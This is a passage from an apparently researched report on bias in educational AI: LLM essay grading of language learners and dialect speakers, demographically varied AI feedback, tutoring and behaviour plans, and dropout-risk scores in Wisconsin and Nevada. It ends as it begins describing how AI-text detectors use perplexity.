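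For each question, the researchers trained four versions of the scorer. One learned only from English language learners' answers, one only from other students' answers, one from the natural mix (about 15% language learners) and one from an equal mix. All four had the same number of training answers, so only the mix differed. Each version scored a test set with the natural mix, and the researchers compared the gap between the two groups' average machine scores with the gap between their average human scores.

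On six questions with answers from about 30,000 language learners, the proportion of language learners in the training data made almost no difference. The median gap between language learners and other students was 0.54 points in the human scores and between 0.52 and 0.55 in the scores from the four versions of the grader. The version trained without any language learners' answers produced a gap of 0.55.

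Ten questions had only about 200 language learners' answers each, and there the mix mattered a great deal:

| Source of the scores | Median gap between language learners and others | Median share of answers scored correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 0.49 | (benchmark) |
| Trained on the natural mix | 0.47 | 76% |
| Trained on other students only | 0.43 | 74% |
| Trained on an equal mix | 0.37 | 76% |
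| Trained on language learners only | 0.14 | 54% |

A scorer that often confuses good answers with bad ones will pull any two groups towards the same average, so a smaller gap isn't necessarily good news for language learners. The version with the smallest gap mis-scored nearly half the answers. The equal mix is harder to judge, because it was as accurate overall as the natural mix but narrowed the gap well below the one in the human scores. It favoured language learners if the human scores were right, but it may have been fairer than the human raters if they had under-marked those students.

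Guo and colleagues conclude that AI scoring introduces no bias when there is enough training data. Their largest samples support this for short science answers. The evidence from the middle group, with about 1,000 language learners per question, is much weaker than it appears. That group had only five questions, which gives five pairs to compare, and with so few the significance test they used can't reach the conventional 5% level whatever the scores are. The accuracy figures also combine language learners and other students, so poor scoring of language learners' answers might not be visible in the total.

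Gayed's study provides a second check on this explanation. Chinese speakers wrote 83 of the 480 essays used to fine-tune Gemma, more than any other group, but still received below-average scores for their band. Korean and Spanish speakers wrote similar numbers of essays (56 and 52), but Gemma's scores were low for one group and high for the other. So the make-up of the fine-tuning set doesn't explain his results. Neither experiment tested the effect of the text from which an LLM first learns language, where formal standard English is probably heavily over-represented. A teacher who pastes an essay into a chatbot relies entirely on that earlier training.

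### Working out who wrote the essay

An LLM might also infer a student's background from the writing and mark accordingly. *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias* tests whether the inference and the marking are linked. The researchers, at Monash University, gave GPT-4o about 5,600 PERSUADE essays on six topics and asked it to guess each writer's gender and whether the writer was a native English speaker. In separate sessions, they had it score the same essays from 1 to 6. They then compared the scoring errors on essays where the guess was right with those where it was wrong or the model had answered "uncertain".

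GPT-4o guessed the writer's gender for only about 8% of essays, and about 92% of those guesses were right. It guessed language background for nearly every essay and was right about 82% of the time. Always answering "native" would have been more accurate, because about 90% of the essays were by native speakers. GPT-4o did better than that simple rule on only one of the six topics, distance learning. On the other five, it must have mistaken many native speakers for non-native ones.

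When GPT-4o correctly guessed a writer's language background, its average scoring error was about 0.21 points larger for non-native writers than for native writers. Otherwise, the error was about 0.04 points smaller for non-native writers. Gender made little difference either way.

The study can't show whether GPT-4o marks non-native writers less fairly because it recognises them as non-native. The essays it correctly identified are presumably the ones with the most obvious signs of second-language English, and those signs could throw off the score by themselves. A non-native student who writes like a native speaker would then avoid both being identified and the larger scoring error. A counterfactual test that varied the writer's stated background in the prompt while keeping the essay the same could separate the two explanations.

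The link also varies by topic. In the Monash researchers' regressions for each topic, it was positive on three topics, negative on one and not significant on two. Two-thirds of the non-native writers' essays were on distance learning, so that topic weighs heavily on the overall result. The same topic stood out in Kwako and Ormerod's study of XLNet. They tested whether the model's internal representation of an essay, the numbers from which it computes a score, also predicted the writer's group. The prediction was weak for nearly every topic and group. The only exception was the distance-learning essays, where it identified English language learners well. Something about those essays makes language background unusually easy to detect, and this may not be true of student writing in general.

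### When a penalty for language is fair

Whether a mark is biased depends on what the test is supposed to measure. Grammar should count in an English test but is usually irrelevant in a science answer. *Identifying Biases in Large Language Model Assessment of Linguistically Diverse Texts* (Meng, Karumbaiah and colleagues, 2025) uses the testing profession's term for such irrelevant features, "construct-irrelevant", where the construct is the knowledge or skill being tested. Its example is a student's answer to a science question that is scientifically accurate but misspelt.

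Suppose a science test asks why a roller-coaster car speeds up on its way down. The rubric gives one point each for saying that potential energy falls, that kinetic energy rises and that the total stays the same. A student writes: "When car is going down, potential energy is becoming less and kinetic is becoming more. All energy together stay same." The answer contains all three ideas, so it deserves 3 out of 3. If an LLM grader gives it a 2 but would have given the same ideas a 3 in standard English, the lost point is an illegitimate penalty.

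Now suppose an English test uses the same question, with three points for content and three for grammar. The student might get three for content and one for grammar. That two-point deduction is legitimate, even if language learners lose those points more often than other students.

The science grader's penalty would turn into a subgroup difference even though it applies the same rule to everybody:

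subgroup difference = −penalty × (share of group A affected − share of group B affected)

If an automated grader deducts one point for certain phrasing, and that phrasing appears in 60% of language learners' correct answers but only 10% of other students', the language learners' average score on correct answers falls by half a point relative to their classmates'. This happens even if the grader has no information about who is a language learner.

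Many essay rubrics reward both the argument and the language, so it is often less clear whether a grader is wrong to deduct marks for language mistakes. Some mistakes are also bad enough to hide what the student meant. A history teacher who wants students to practise formal English may reasonably deduct marks for slang, if the rubric says so and students know about it. The case against an automated grader is strongest when its instructions exclude language from the mark and it counts language anyway.

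### Style penalties when the content is the same

Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, tested that case. They wrote good answers in standard English to 60 questions, 20 each in mathematics, programming and essay writing. They then rewrote each answer in three ways, adding grammar errors, making the language informal, or imitating a non-native speaker ("2x is becoming 8" in one mathematics answer), while trying to keep the content the same. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B graded all the answers from 1 to 10, with instructions not to penalise grammar, spelling, style or non-standard English.

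Both models penalised all three kinds of rewriting in essays:

| Change to the essay | Average loss, Llama 3.3 70B | Average loss, Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Grammar errors | 0.60 | 0.30 |

The losses in mathematics and programming were mostly close to zero. The only significant one was 0.40 points, when Qwen graded mathematics in non-native phrasing. A likely reason is that a model can check whether x equals 4 however the student phrases it, but it has no such check for the quality of an argument and may judge fluency instead. Jadhav and colleagues suggest that informal language fared worst because it appears mostly in low-quality text in LLMs' training data, but this is a guess, as they did not examine that data.

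The essay results probably overstate the penalty for real students. The researchers wrote and rewrote the answers themselves, and nobody independent checked that the content stayed the same. Turning an argument into slang can make it less precise, which may explain some of the lost marks. The experiment also changed every answer thoroughly, whereas real students vary in how informally they write. The direction of the effect is still convincing, because both models penalised all three styles despite the instructions.

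Meng and colleagues ran a larger experiment using 5,875 real essays by US students in grades 7 to 10. They used a program to insert spelling errors, Spanish nouns, Spanish words that resemble English ones, or phrases that mix the two languages. GPT-4o scored the original and altered versions out of 100, with instructions to judge the content and ignore language errors. It also scored each original a second time so the researchers could measure how much its marks varied when the essay stayed the same.

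The alterations lowered the average score in all but the weakest quarter of essays, and the score fell further as the researchers inserted more of them. Spelling errors lowered it most, perhaps partly because the program could misspell any word but could only replace English nouns with Spanish ones, so misspelling the same percentage of eligible words changed far more of the text.

The main effect on the weakest essays was random error. After the program replaced 40% of the eligible words with their Spanish look-alikes, one essay's mark fell from 45 to 0 and another's rose from 15 to 60. These were among the most extreme cases, but marks for the altered essays were almost always more scattered than repeat marks for the originals. A bilingual student who uses Spanish words in an essay may therefore get a less reliable mark even if bilingual students as a group lose little on average, so a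 school that compares only group averages would miss the problem.

Automated graders don't have to react to style in this way. *NLP-Enabled Automated Assessment of Scientific Explanations* describes PyrEval, a program that looks for the expected scientific ideas in an answer. It was used on essays by 307 eighth-graders who explained their own roller-coaster designs in terms of energy. Compared with manual assessment, it did not penalise non-standard writing, such as subjects and verbs that don't agree. PyrEval is much narrower in scope than a general LLM because somebody must first decide which ideas a good answer contains, so it is suitable for physics explanations but of little use for personal essays.

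### African American English

Many Black Americans speak African American English, a dialect with its own consistent grammar. In "They be similar", for example, the unchanged "be" can show that something is usual or continuing. A grader that treats such forms as mistakes penalises students for following the rules of the English they grew up with.

LLMs tend to favour standard English over African American English. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) gave six models text in the dialect and measured whether each assigned a higher probability to a continuation in the dialect or in standard English. All six favoured standard English, and grammatical features triggered this preference most strongly. A model that assigns a dialect low probability might also mark it as wrong, though the paper did not test grading.

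Whether automated graders mark nonstandard English differently seems to depend on the subject. For *Nonstandard English and the Automated Scoring of Open-Ended Math Problems* (2025), Siedahmed, Kodwani and colleagues collected 394 real answers to mathematics questions from schools with many Black students. Each answer contained at least one of four features of nonstandard English, such as a double negative or "I done it". One researcher copied each answer and changed only those features to standard English. GPT-4o then scored the originals and the copies from 0 to 4.

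The original answers averaged 0.02 points less than the copies with one dialect feature removed, which is a negligible difference. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.13 points less to 0.09 more, so a large penalty for a single feature is unlikely. But the copies often still contained other features of the dialect, along with spelling mistakes, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect of writing the whole answer in standard English, and a penalty for the dialect as a whole could be larger.

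Siedahmed and colleagues also tried a prompt that described the dialect features and told GPT-4o not to penalise them. Scores rose by 0.34 points for the original answers and by 0.26 for the standardised copies, which the researchers interpret as a sign that such instructions may reduce bias. However, the ordinary prompt required a complete explanation or justification for a 4, the top mark, while the dialect prompt required only complete and correct work. This looser requirement could have raised both sets of scores, so the main evidence about dialect is the small difference of 0.08 points between the two increases.

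Siedahmed and colleagues describe earlier experiments that produced a different result for essays. GPT-4 gave lower scores to essays with features of African American English than to essays without them, though the penalty was slightly smaller than human markers had given in similar tests. Instructing GPT-4 to accept the dialect reduced the penalty but did not remove it. Jadhav and colleagues found a similar contrast between essays and mathematics for informal and non-native writing, which makes both findings more credible.

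### Signs of social class

Mathematics answers can also reveal a student's background through what they mention. *Dollar General or Whole Foods?*, a paper for the American Educational Research Association's 2026 meeting, describes a test with two versions of a student's work. The word problems in one version mentioned an expensive grocery chain, a Tesla and violin recitals, while those in the other mentioned a discount store, a pickup truck and quinceañeras, which many Latin American families hold for a girl's fifteenth birthday. The calculations were meant to be identical, with four of six answers right, so both versions deserved 67%. Eight LLMs graded each version 30 times.

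Two of the eight models clearly favoured the wealthier version. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave the poorer version about 10 percentage points less, and GPT-4 Turbo gave it about 2 points less. Five models showed no difference, and GPT-4o mini favoured the poorer version slightly, by an amount that chance could explain.

The five zeros are weak evidence of fairness. Several models missed the wrong answers and gave both versions full marks, and when a grader gives everyone 100%, a bias would not show up in the scores.

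The 10-point gap also needs careful reading because it comes from only two pieces of work, although Gemini 2.0 Flash marked them consistently across thirty repeat gradings. The poorer version carried an ethnic cue as well as signs of class, so their effects can't be separated. In the paper's sample problem, the final answer is $23.03 in the wealthier version and $23.0 in the poorer one. This may be a typing error in the paper, but if the models saw these answers, a strict marker had a reason to treat the two differently. A stronger test would use many pairs of answers, change one cue at a time and include only models that notice the mistakes.

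## Does AI feedback and advice change when the tool is told who the student is?

The graders in the last section mostly worked from the student's text alone, but in practice a tool often has more information about the student. A teacher may type in facts about the student, hoping for better-tailored advice, or a school may connect the tool to its records. MagicSchool, a US company that sells AI tools for teachers, lets school districts decide whether to use student information for personalisation. A first name alone can also suggest a student's sex or ethnicity.

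Telling an AI tool who the student is can change the scores it gives. *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (2025) describes an experiment by Warr in which ChatGPT 3.5 scored identical writing differently depending on the student's stated race, social class and type of school. This information can also affect written comments, where differences are harder to spot because there are no numbers to compare.

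### The same essay with different descriptions

*Marked Pedagogies* (Tan, Phalen and Demszky, 2026) reports a counterfactual test of written feedback on 600 persuasive essays by US eighth-graders from the PERSUADE collection. Half were letters to a principal about compulsory community service, and half argued that a face-like shape on Mars is a natural landform. GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B each commented on every essay. The basic prompt told the model to act as a middle school English teacher and write comments that would help the student revise. Other versions added one sentence about the student, such as "The student is White" or "The student has a learning disability designation."

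The researchers then looked for words that became more or less common when the description changed. They compared Black, Hispanic and Asian students with White ones, female with male, unmotivated with motivated, and low achievers with high achievers. For English language learners and students with learning disabilities, the comparison was with the basic prompt. For each word they calculated:

log-odds ratio = log (odds of the word in one set of comments / odds of the word in the other)

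If "grammar" accounts for 60 of every 10,000 words in one set and 20 in the other, its odds are about three times as high in the first set, which gives a log-odds ratio of 1.1. A word that appeared three times in one set and once in the other would have the same ratio, but chance could easily produce that difference. The method therefore pulls the estimates for rare words towards zero and divides each estimate by its standard error to get a z-score. Even without the pull towards zero, "grammar" would score about 4.3 and the rare word just under 1. Tan and colleagues kept words that scored above 1.96 or below −1.96, appeared at least 30 times and stood out in more than one model. After removing words about the essay topics, they listed the top 20 for each description.

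The last two columns below show how much of the feedback came from each list, excluding topic words and very common words such as "the".

| Description added to the prompt | Some words that became more common | Share without a description | Share with the description |
|---|---|---|---|
| English language learner | spelling, verb, tense, vocabulary | 4.9% | 8.7% |
| Learning disability | try, easier, shorter, simpler | 3.3% | 6.6% |
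| Low achievement | should, spelling, proofread, unclear | 10.6% | 13.0% |
| Unmotivated | let's, great, love, why | 5.8% | 10.1% |
| Black | powerful, systemic, perspective, excellent | 1.0% | 2.9% |
| Hispanic | English, family, cultural, vocabulary | 1.7% | 3.7% |
| Asian | respect, academic, education, polished | 2.4% | 3.9% |
| Female | love, empathy, wonderful, we | 6.1% | 6.7% |

For English language learners, the share of language-correction words rose by 78%. Black students had the largest proportional rise, 180%, but from a starting share of only 1% of the words. Some increase was almost guaranteed in every row of the table, because the researchers had chosen each word list for being more common under that description. The table is useful for the size of the changes, which was small for female students.

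Comments for language learners also used words such as "evidence", "reasoning" and "counterargument" less often. Tan and colleagues conclude that grammar correction took the place of help with ideas. That is plausible, but their method compares shares of words, so the share about argument would also fall if a model made all its usual comments on the argument and then added several on grammar.

For Black students, the models praised more and criticised less. One comment called a student's personal story "powerful", and others encouraged students to write about their own experience or about systemic problems. The words "evidence", "claim" and "unclear" appeared less often than in comments for White students. Tan and colleagues also say that the feedback assumed weak English in Black, Hispanic and Asian students. Their word lists support this for Hispanic students, and to some extent for Asian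 students, but hardly for Black students. Comments for Black students contained "grammar", "spelling" and "correct" less often than comments for White students, so Black students seem to have received less correction of every kind.

The models wrote that they loved girls' confidence, and advised boys to add evidence and reasoning. Feedback to students described as unmotivated was cheerful, with words like "let's" and "great", but it also used "why", "explain" and "specific" more often. So a warmer tone didn't always come with less substantive advice.

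### Names alone and newer models

Tan and colleagues also replaced the descriptions with names, such as Lakisha, Juan and Emily. When the name was associated with Black people, the models used more words from the list for Black students. When the name was not both White and male, they used modestly more words from the lists for learning disability and low motivation. These effects were smaller and less consistent than the effects of explicit descriptions, so a teacher who types only a first name probably gets a weaker version of the pattern, at least from these models.

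The findings about race and gender also depend on the assignment. When the researchers analysed the two essay topics separately, only 24% to 38% of the top words for race and gender matched between topics, compared with 63% to 72% for the other descriptions. Some of the words that didn't match were near-synonyms, but two assignments are still limited evidence of how an LLM treats Asian or Hispanic students in general.

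The study also left out the newest models, as Sparks (2026) notes in *AI Changes Its Feedback on Students' Writing When It Knows Their Race*, though she adds that schools' writing tools commonly run on the models it did test. Du, Borchers and Cukurova (2025), in *Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics*, tested some later models but looked only at gender. Their prompt described the writer as John from an all-boys school, Emily from an all-girls school or Alex from a mixed school. They converted each model's comments on 600 essays into lists of numbers, which are closer together when the comments have similar meanings, and measured the distance between the comments for John and Emily.

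Gemini 2.5 Pro and two DeepSeek models showed no detectable difference in feedback based on the writer's gender. Feedback did differ for GPT-5 mini (an effect size of about 0.2), the older GPT-4o mini (about 0.6) and Llama 3 8B (about 1.1). By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. Some of the measured difference may be trivial, since a comment that opens with "Emily" differs from one that opens with "John" even if the advice is the same. But when the researchers read a sample of the comments, they found that the models more often offered boys choices and gave girls instructions.

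Changing the essay itself had a more general effect. When Du and colleagues replaced male words in an essay with female ones (such as "he" with "she"), the feedback from all six models shifted slightly. Replacing female words with male ones made almost no difference, which the researchers found surprising and did not explain.

### Why extra praise can harm a student

Suppose two students write the same letter to their principal, claiming that everyone would enjoy community service but giving no evidence. One student gets feedback that the claim needs an example, while the other reads only that the letter is powerful. The first student knows what to fix before the final draft. The second may well enjoy the feedback more, but hands in the same paragraph and loses marks under a rubric that rewards evidence.

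Tan and colleagues connect the LLMs' behaviour to psychologists' findings that people who assess minority students' work tend to praise too much and to hold back criticism for fear of seeming racist. A student can take easy praise as a sign that nobody expects anything better. The study did not measure harm, because no students revised their essays using the comments and no teachers rated them. The case for harm rests on earlier research about feedback and on the fact that students can't act on advice they don't get. Praise is not a problem when it comes with the same criticism other students get.

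### When adapting feedback is justified

Good teachers vary their comments from student to student, and Tan and colleagues accept that adapting to a student may be better than ignoring who the student is. *AI Teacher Assistants*, a guide from the US non-profit Common Sense Media, which reviews technology for children, recommends telling these tools about students' learning needs.

It is reasonable to draw a line between changing how a student gets help and lowering what the student is expected to learn. In *Are AI Teacher Assistants Reliable?* (Prothero, 2025), Robbie Torney, who runs Common Sense Media's AI programmes, gives the example of a tool that rewrites a text so that a struggling reader can follow it. This may help with one lesson, but a student who reads only easier texts for a whole year makes no progress towards the texts that classmates are reading.

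When the prompt in Tan and colleagues' study mentioned a learning disability, some of the changes in the models' feedback could be good teaching. The models used plainer words and broke advice into steps, which may help a student who finds long instructions hard to follow. But they also pushed students towards shorter, simpler sentences and used "argument", "reasoning" and "analysis" less often. Those changes affect the learning goal, because the student would practise writing tidy sentences while other students practised making a case.

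The prompt also gave the models very little to adapt to. "Learning disability" covers difficulties with reading, writing and arithmetic, among others, and a student who struggles with arithmetic may need no help with an essay about Mars. If a sentence is too long, the model can detect that from the essay and should point it out to any student. The label adds useful information only when it describes a need that the essay doesn't show.

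The same reasoning applies to English language learners. Extra help with verb tenses is justified for a student who gets them wrong, as long as the student still gets comments on the argument. Katrina Sacurom, a fifth-grade teacher in Texas who built her own AI writing coach, told Sparks that she avoids giving it background about particular students. She might tell it that a student usually writes one to three sentences and should aim for four or five, which describes the work and sets a higher goal without giving the model a label for the student.

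### Tutoring, lesson content and advice

Telling the tool who the student is might change more than its comments on essays. *EduFair-Bench* (Zhao, Radmehr and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2025 study by Weissburg and others in which LLMs gave students systematically different explanations according to their income and disability status. Tan and colleagues cite the same study as evidence that models choose stereotyped learning content, including by race.

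Zhao and colleagues had five LLMs each tutor a simulated student in mathematics, physics and chemistry. The student was another LLM with fixed instructions. Only the tutor received a description of the student, such as "female", "immigrant" or "low-income". A further LLM rated each of the tutor's turns on whether the tutor spotted the mistake, avoided giving away the answer, broke the problem into steps, offered a usable next step and corrected the student in a suitable tone. The researchers had checked this LLM's judgements against those of three people.

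For each question, the researchers compared the conversations under two descriptions and ranked the differences by size. They then calculated:

r = (W⁺ − W⁻) / (W⁺ + W⁻)

Here W⁺ is the sum of the ranks that favour one group and W⁻ is the sum that favour the other. An r of 0 means the two groups did equally well overall, and the researchers treated 0.10 in either direction as large enough to matter. The biggest gaps were by first language and immigration, mostly in physics. For first language, the average size of r was 0.28 for a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and 0.21 for GPT-5 mini. Gaps by gender and income were smaller. Special training in how to teach reduced some gaps and widened others.

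These averages ignore the direction of each gap, so they show that tutoring differed but not which students got worse tutoring. Chance also keeps them above zero. GPT-5 mini had 150 physics questions, and a rough calculation suggests that with that many pairs, chance alone would give an average of about 0.075, or more if many pairs tied. Results close to 0.10 are therefore weak evidence of a real difference, while those above 0.2 are harder to attribute to chance. Real students may also respond quite differently from a simulated one.

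Advice about a student's future can also change, though not always in the direction a stereotype would suggest. In *Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models* (2026), models rated low-income students up to 0.59 points lower on graduation planning than a student with no stated background. They rated African American girls 0.37 points higher on college counselling, whereas research on human counselling has tended to find that people underestimate such students.

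### Behaviour plans for Annie, Lakeesha and Kareem

A behaviour plan sets out how staff should respond when a student disrupts lessons or becomes aggressive. In August 2025, Common Sense Media published a test of AI tools that draft these plans. According to Chalkbeat's *AI teacher tools display racial bias when generating student behavior plans*, the testers gave tools from Google Gemini and MagicSchool a description of a student who struggled with reading and behaved aggressively. They ran the same prompt 50 times with names common among white Americans and 50 times with names common among Black Americans, half of them male and half female.

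The plans differed on average. For Annie, Gemini recommended consistent positive reinforcement and calm responses that would avoid escalation. For Lakeesha, it recommended "immediate" responses to aggression. For Kareem, it recommended that staff set clear expectations and teach replacement behaviours, but it included neither positive reinforcement nor any response to aggression. In *More Schools Are Considering Education-Focused AI Tools* (Coffey, 2025), Torney said that white-associated female names drew more supportive answers, while Black-associated names drew shorter and less helpful ones.

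Google and MagicSchool both said they could not reproduce the results. Their statements to Chalkbeat and Education Week don't explain what tests they ran, so it is hard to know how much weight they deserve. The companies may have used newer versions of their models or judged the plans by other standards, and both had an obvious interest in the outcome. The press accounts and Common Sense Media's own summary give examples of the plans but no counts, so they don't show how large the differences were.

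Two other experiments make the finding more believable. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) found that 18 of 19 LLMs rated texts as more aggressive when they contained names associated with Black people. The texts were not about schools, but behaviour plans depend on judgements about aggression.

The other experiment, in Hardy's (2026) *Autoscoring Anticlimax*, tested a school tool from Khanmigo, the AI assistant of the non-profit Khan Academy, in July 2024. The tool drafts individualised education programmes (IEPs), the legally binding documents that set out what a US school will provide for a child with a disability. Hardy described a third-grader who was struggling in mathematics class and good at sports, and changed only the child's race. Adding meaningless extra spaces to the prompt made the tool produce different plans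 each time. After removing duplicates and a few plans for the wrong grade, he had 69 to compare.

| Recommendation | Black (25 plans) | Hispanic (23 plans) | White (21 plans) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small-group or one-to-one teaching | 28% | 43% | 81% |
| Tutoring by someone other than the teacher | 4% | 0% | 29% |
| Sports themes in mathematics lessons | 64% | 78% | 43% |
| Short-term behaviour goals | 68% | 61% | 24% |
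| Timers to keep the student on task | 48% | 4% | 10% |

The tool gave White children more teaching and Black children more behaviour management, although the prompt mentioned no bad behaviour. It also gave Black and Hispanic children more sports-themed mathematics, although they were no better at sports. Hardy typed the child's race into the box meant for the disability, which few teachers would do, so the gaps may be smaller in ordinary use. The tool may also have changed, since the test is more than two years old.

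In response to the 2025 test, Google switched off the Google Classroom shortcut that asked Gemini for behaviour strategies, pending more testing. MagicSchool says its behaviour tool includes reminders and review steps, and told Chalkbeat that it instructs users to leave out students' names. Common Sense Media now advises teachers not to use AI for behaviour plans or IEPs. Its *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) of Gemini's school version found that the product would still draft IEPs and notices removing a student from school without the information needed to write them properly.

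### Patterns that no single plan reveals

Torney thought the plans for Black-associated names were "pretty good" when he read them one at a time. He noticed the differences only when he compared the whole set with the plans for white-associated names. In Hardy's figures, plans for Black children left out small-group teaching more often, but about one in five plans for White children left it out too, so a teacher who received one such plan for a Black child would have had no reason to be suspicious.

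Detecting such a difference takes more plans than most teachers will ever see. Suppose a tool recommends positive reinforcement in 80% of plans for one group and 60% for another. With 50 plans for each group, the expected counts are 40 and 30, a difference that is only just statistically significant by the usual test. A teacher who writes five behaviour plans a year would need 20 years to collect those 100 plans, and the students would differ in many ways besides their names.

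A teacher would also learn very little about whether a tool is biased by changing the student's name and running the prompt again once. Hardy gave ChatGPT the same third-grader's story twice, and it scored the story 1 out of 2 when the student was described as "White" and then 0 when the student was described as "Black". He presents this as an example of racial bias. It may be, but random variation could produce the same two scores.

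A vendor is much better placed than a teacher to detect these differences because it can run thousands of test prompts on its own product. MagicSchool says it monitors its tools for bias with automated tests and expert reviewers. A school district could run a smaller test. MagicSchool also reminds teachers to check each plan for bias, which can help them catch mistakes that are visible in a single plan. In every group, for example, more than half of Hardy's plans included training for school staff, which doesn't belong in a child's IEP. An experienced teacher would probably cross that out but would have no way of knowing that a child of another race would have been offered a tutor.

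## What happens when a tool flags a student as at risk or as a cheat?

Some school software gives a teacher only a label, such as "high risk" for a student or "AI-generated" for an essay, usually with a number beside it. That leaves the teacher less to read and question than the several paragraphs of a behaviour plan. Early-warning systems predict which students won't graduate on time, and AI-text detectors estimate whether a program wrote an essay. Both compare a score with a cut-off, and wherever a school or vendor sets it, some students will get a label they don't deserve.

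### How a dropout-risk score works

Wisconsin's Department of Public Instruction launched its Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) in 2012. For each student in grades 6 to 9, DEWS used the previous year's attendance, suspensions, changes of school and state test results, as well as which school the student attended and demographic details such as race and family income. The department trained its models on five earlier year groups whose graduation results it already knew. The models then gave each student a score from 0 to 100 for their chance of finishing high school within four years. According to the department's *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards*, a score of 60 meant that 60% of earlier students with very similar records had graduated on time.

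DEWS put a margin of error around the score, usually about 3 points, and compared the result with a cut-off of 78.5:

- high risk: score + margin is below 78.5
- moderate risk: 78.5 falls between score − margin and score + margin
- low risk: score − margin is above 78.5

With a margin of 3, a student who scored 74 was high risk, one who scored 77 was moderate and one who scored 83 was low. The department chose the cut-off of 78.5 to balance the number of students in the three categories, but let schools set their own. About 11% of students got the high-risk label each year.

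### Which students Wisconsin's labels got wrong

Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, compared the predictions for about 215,000 eighth-graders with what happened to them. Nearly 97% of the low-risk students graduated on time, as did 83% of the moderate-risk students and just under 70% of the high-risk students. The labels sorted students fairly well, but most high-risk students still graduated on time. This was partly deliberate. In PBS Wisconsin's *Todd Feathers on the Wisconsin Dropout Early Warning System*, Feathers, who investigated DEWS for the news site The Markup, explains that the department had set it to accept more false alarms. That is sensible if a false alarm only leads to an unnecessary meeting with a counsellor.

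Privacy International's *Wisconsin schools use early warning system to identify potential dropouts*, a summary of The Markup's investigation, reports a false alarm rate 42 percentage points higher for Black students than for White students, and 18 points higher for Hispanic students. Perdomo and colleagues found a disparity that seems to go in the opposite direction. Among students with a true graduation rate of 80%, White students had scores of around 35 and non-White students had scores closer to 60. A school that helped the lowest scorers first would therefore reach White students before non-White students who needed help just as much.

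Both findings can be true. The invented figures below are for two groups with graduation rates of 94% and 75%, close to the rates for White and Black students in Wisconsin in 2019–20.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Labelled high risk | 100 | 500 |
| Labelled high risk but graduated | 70 | 300 |
| All graduates | 940 | 750 |
| Share of labels that were wrong | 70% | 60% |
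| Share of graduates wrongly labelled | 7% | 40% |

A high-risk label is more often correct in group B, yet a graduate from group B is more than five times as likely to have had a false one. This is because more students in group B are in real danger of dropping out, so more of its eventual graduates have records that look risky. If The Markup's false-alarm rate is, as is usual, the share of graduates wrongly labelled, the gap shows that a much larger share of Black graduates had a discouraging label on their records. It doesn't by itself show that DEWS exaggerated the risk for Black students.

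### Whether the label changed graduation

Students who scored just above and just below the cut-off were nearly identical apart from their labels, so the difference in their graduation rates estimates the label's effect. Perdomo and colleagues made this comparison, which economists call a regression discontinuity design, in districts that used the system. They had 1,888 students near the line between moderate and high risk. The high-risk label raised on-time graduation by an estimated 4.8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2 to 11.6. Being labeled moderate rather than low risk raised it by an estimated 2.2 points, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.1.

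The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023) reported from the researchers' early findings that DEWS had no effect on the graduation of high-risk students. That is too strong, because the interval includes both no effect and a large benefit. Students told The Markup that the label was stigmatising and discouraging, but based on the same interval, the label is unlikely to have lowered graduation near the cut-off by more than about two points overall. The comparison can't show how the label affected students with scores far below the cut-off.

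One possible reason for the uncertain benefit is that schools had a prediction but no set response. The department advised schools to prioritize high-risk students, but according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), it never prescribed what to do about a score, and nobody systematically recorded what schools did. Perdomo and colleagues also argue that Wisconsin could have directed help just as well using only information about schools and districts. Five schools accounted for 10% of the state's dropouts, and giving those schools extra money wouldn't have required labeling any child.

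The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction withdrew the scores on 12 October 2023, said it was evaluating the system's future, and told districts to use their own data.

### Nevada's risk score and school funding

In Nevada, a risk score affects how much money schools get. *Understanding the At-Risk Indicator* (Tanner, Krausen and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the first machine-learning measure of student need in any US state's funding formula. The company Infinite Campus calculates the score from about 70 pieces of data per student. These include grades, lateness, changes of address and immigrant status, according to Great Basin Sun's *Lawmaker questions why state is using secret algorithm*. Students in the lowest fifth of scores statewide count as at risk. In the 2025 fiscal year, each at-risk student brought the school district about $3,300 on top of the basic $9,414, unless the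 student already attracted funding for special education or as an English language learner.

When this system wrongly flags a student as at risk, the school gets extra money, so missing a student who needs help is the worse mistake. The Hawaii Tribune-Herald describes a Nevada school with more than 250 low-income children, about a dozen of them homeless, where the system identified nobody as at risk. Those children may all have been likely to graduate, but the principal couldn't check, and said the school still didn't know how the system worked.

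In 2023–24, 46% of Black students, 23% of Hispanic students, 9% of White students and 4% of Asian students received the label. These figures can't establish whether the label is biased, because Tanner and colleagues did not compare the scores with later graduation. They found that students with the label had much lower test results than others, which suggests the score identifies students in difficulty, but it could still be less accurate for one group than another.

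The cut-off is also relative, so if every student in Nevada improved equally, a fifth would still be flagged as at risk. A student who improves more than others can lose the funding that helped. Educate Nevada Now's *Hope for Systemic Support for At-Risk Students Reduced to Triage* reports that nearly 17,000 students lost the designation between 2022–23 and 2023–24 because their scores no longer qualified. The group campaigns for a measure of family poverty instead, which would cover 90,000 to 100,000 students rather than about 60,000 and would change less from year to year.

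Nevada was still using the score in May 2026. Its school funding commission had voted in March 2024 to remove the one-fifth limit from state law and let the state education board decide how many students qualify. The Nevada Commission on School Funding's *Bill Draft Request* (2026) lists that change as one of four possible subjects for the single bill the commission may propose.

### How AI-text detectors score an essay

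Many AI-text detectors measure how predictable an essay is. They run it through a language model, which assigns a probability to each word given the words before it, and combine the probabilities into a figure called perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log P(wordᵢ | earlier words))

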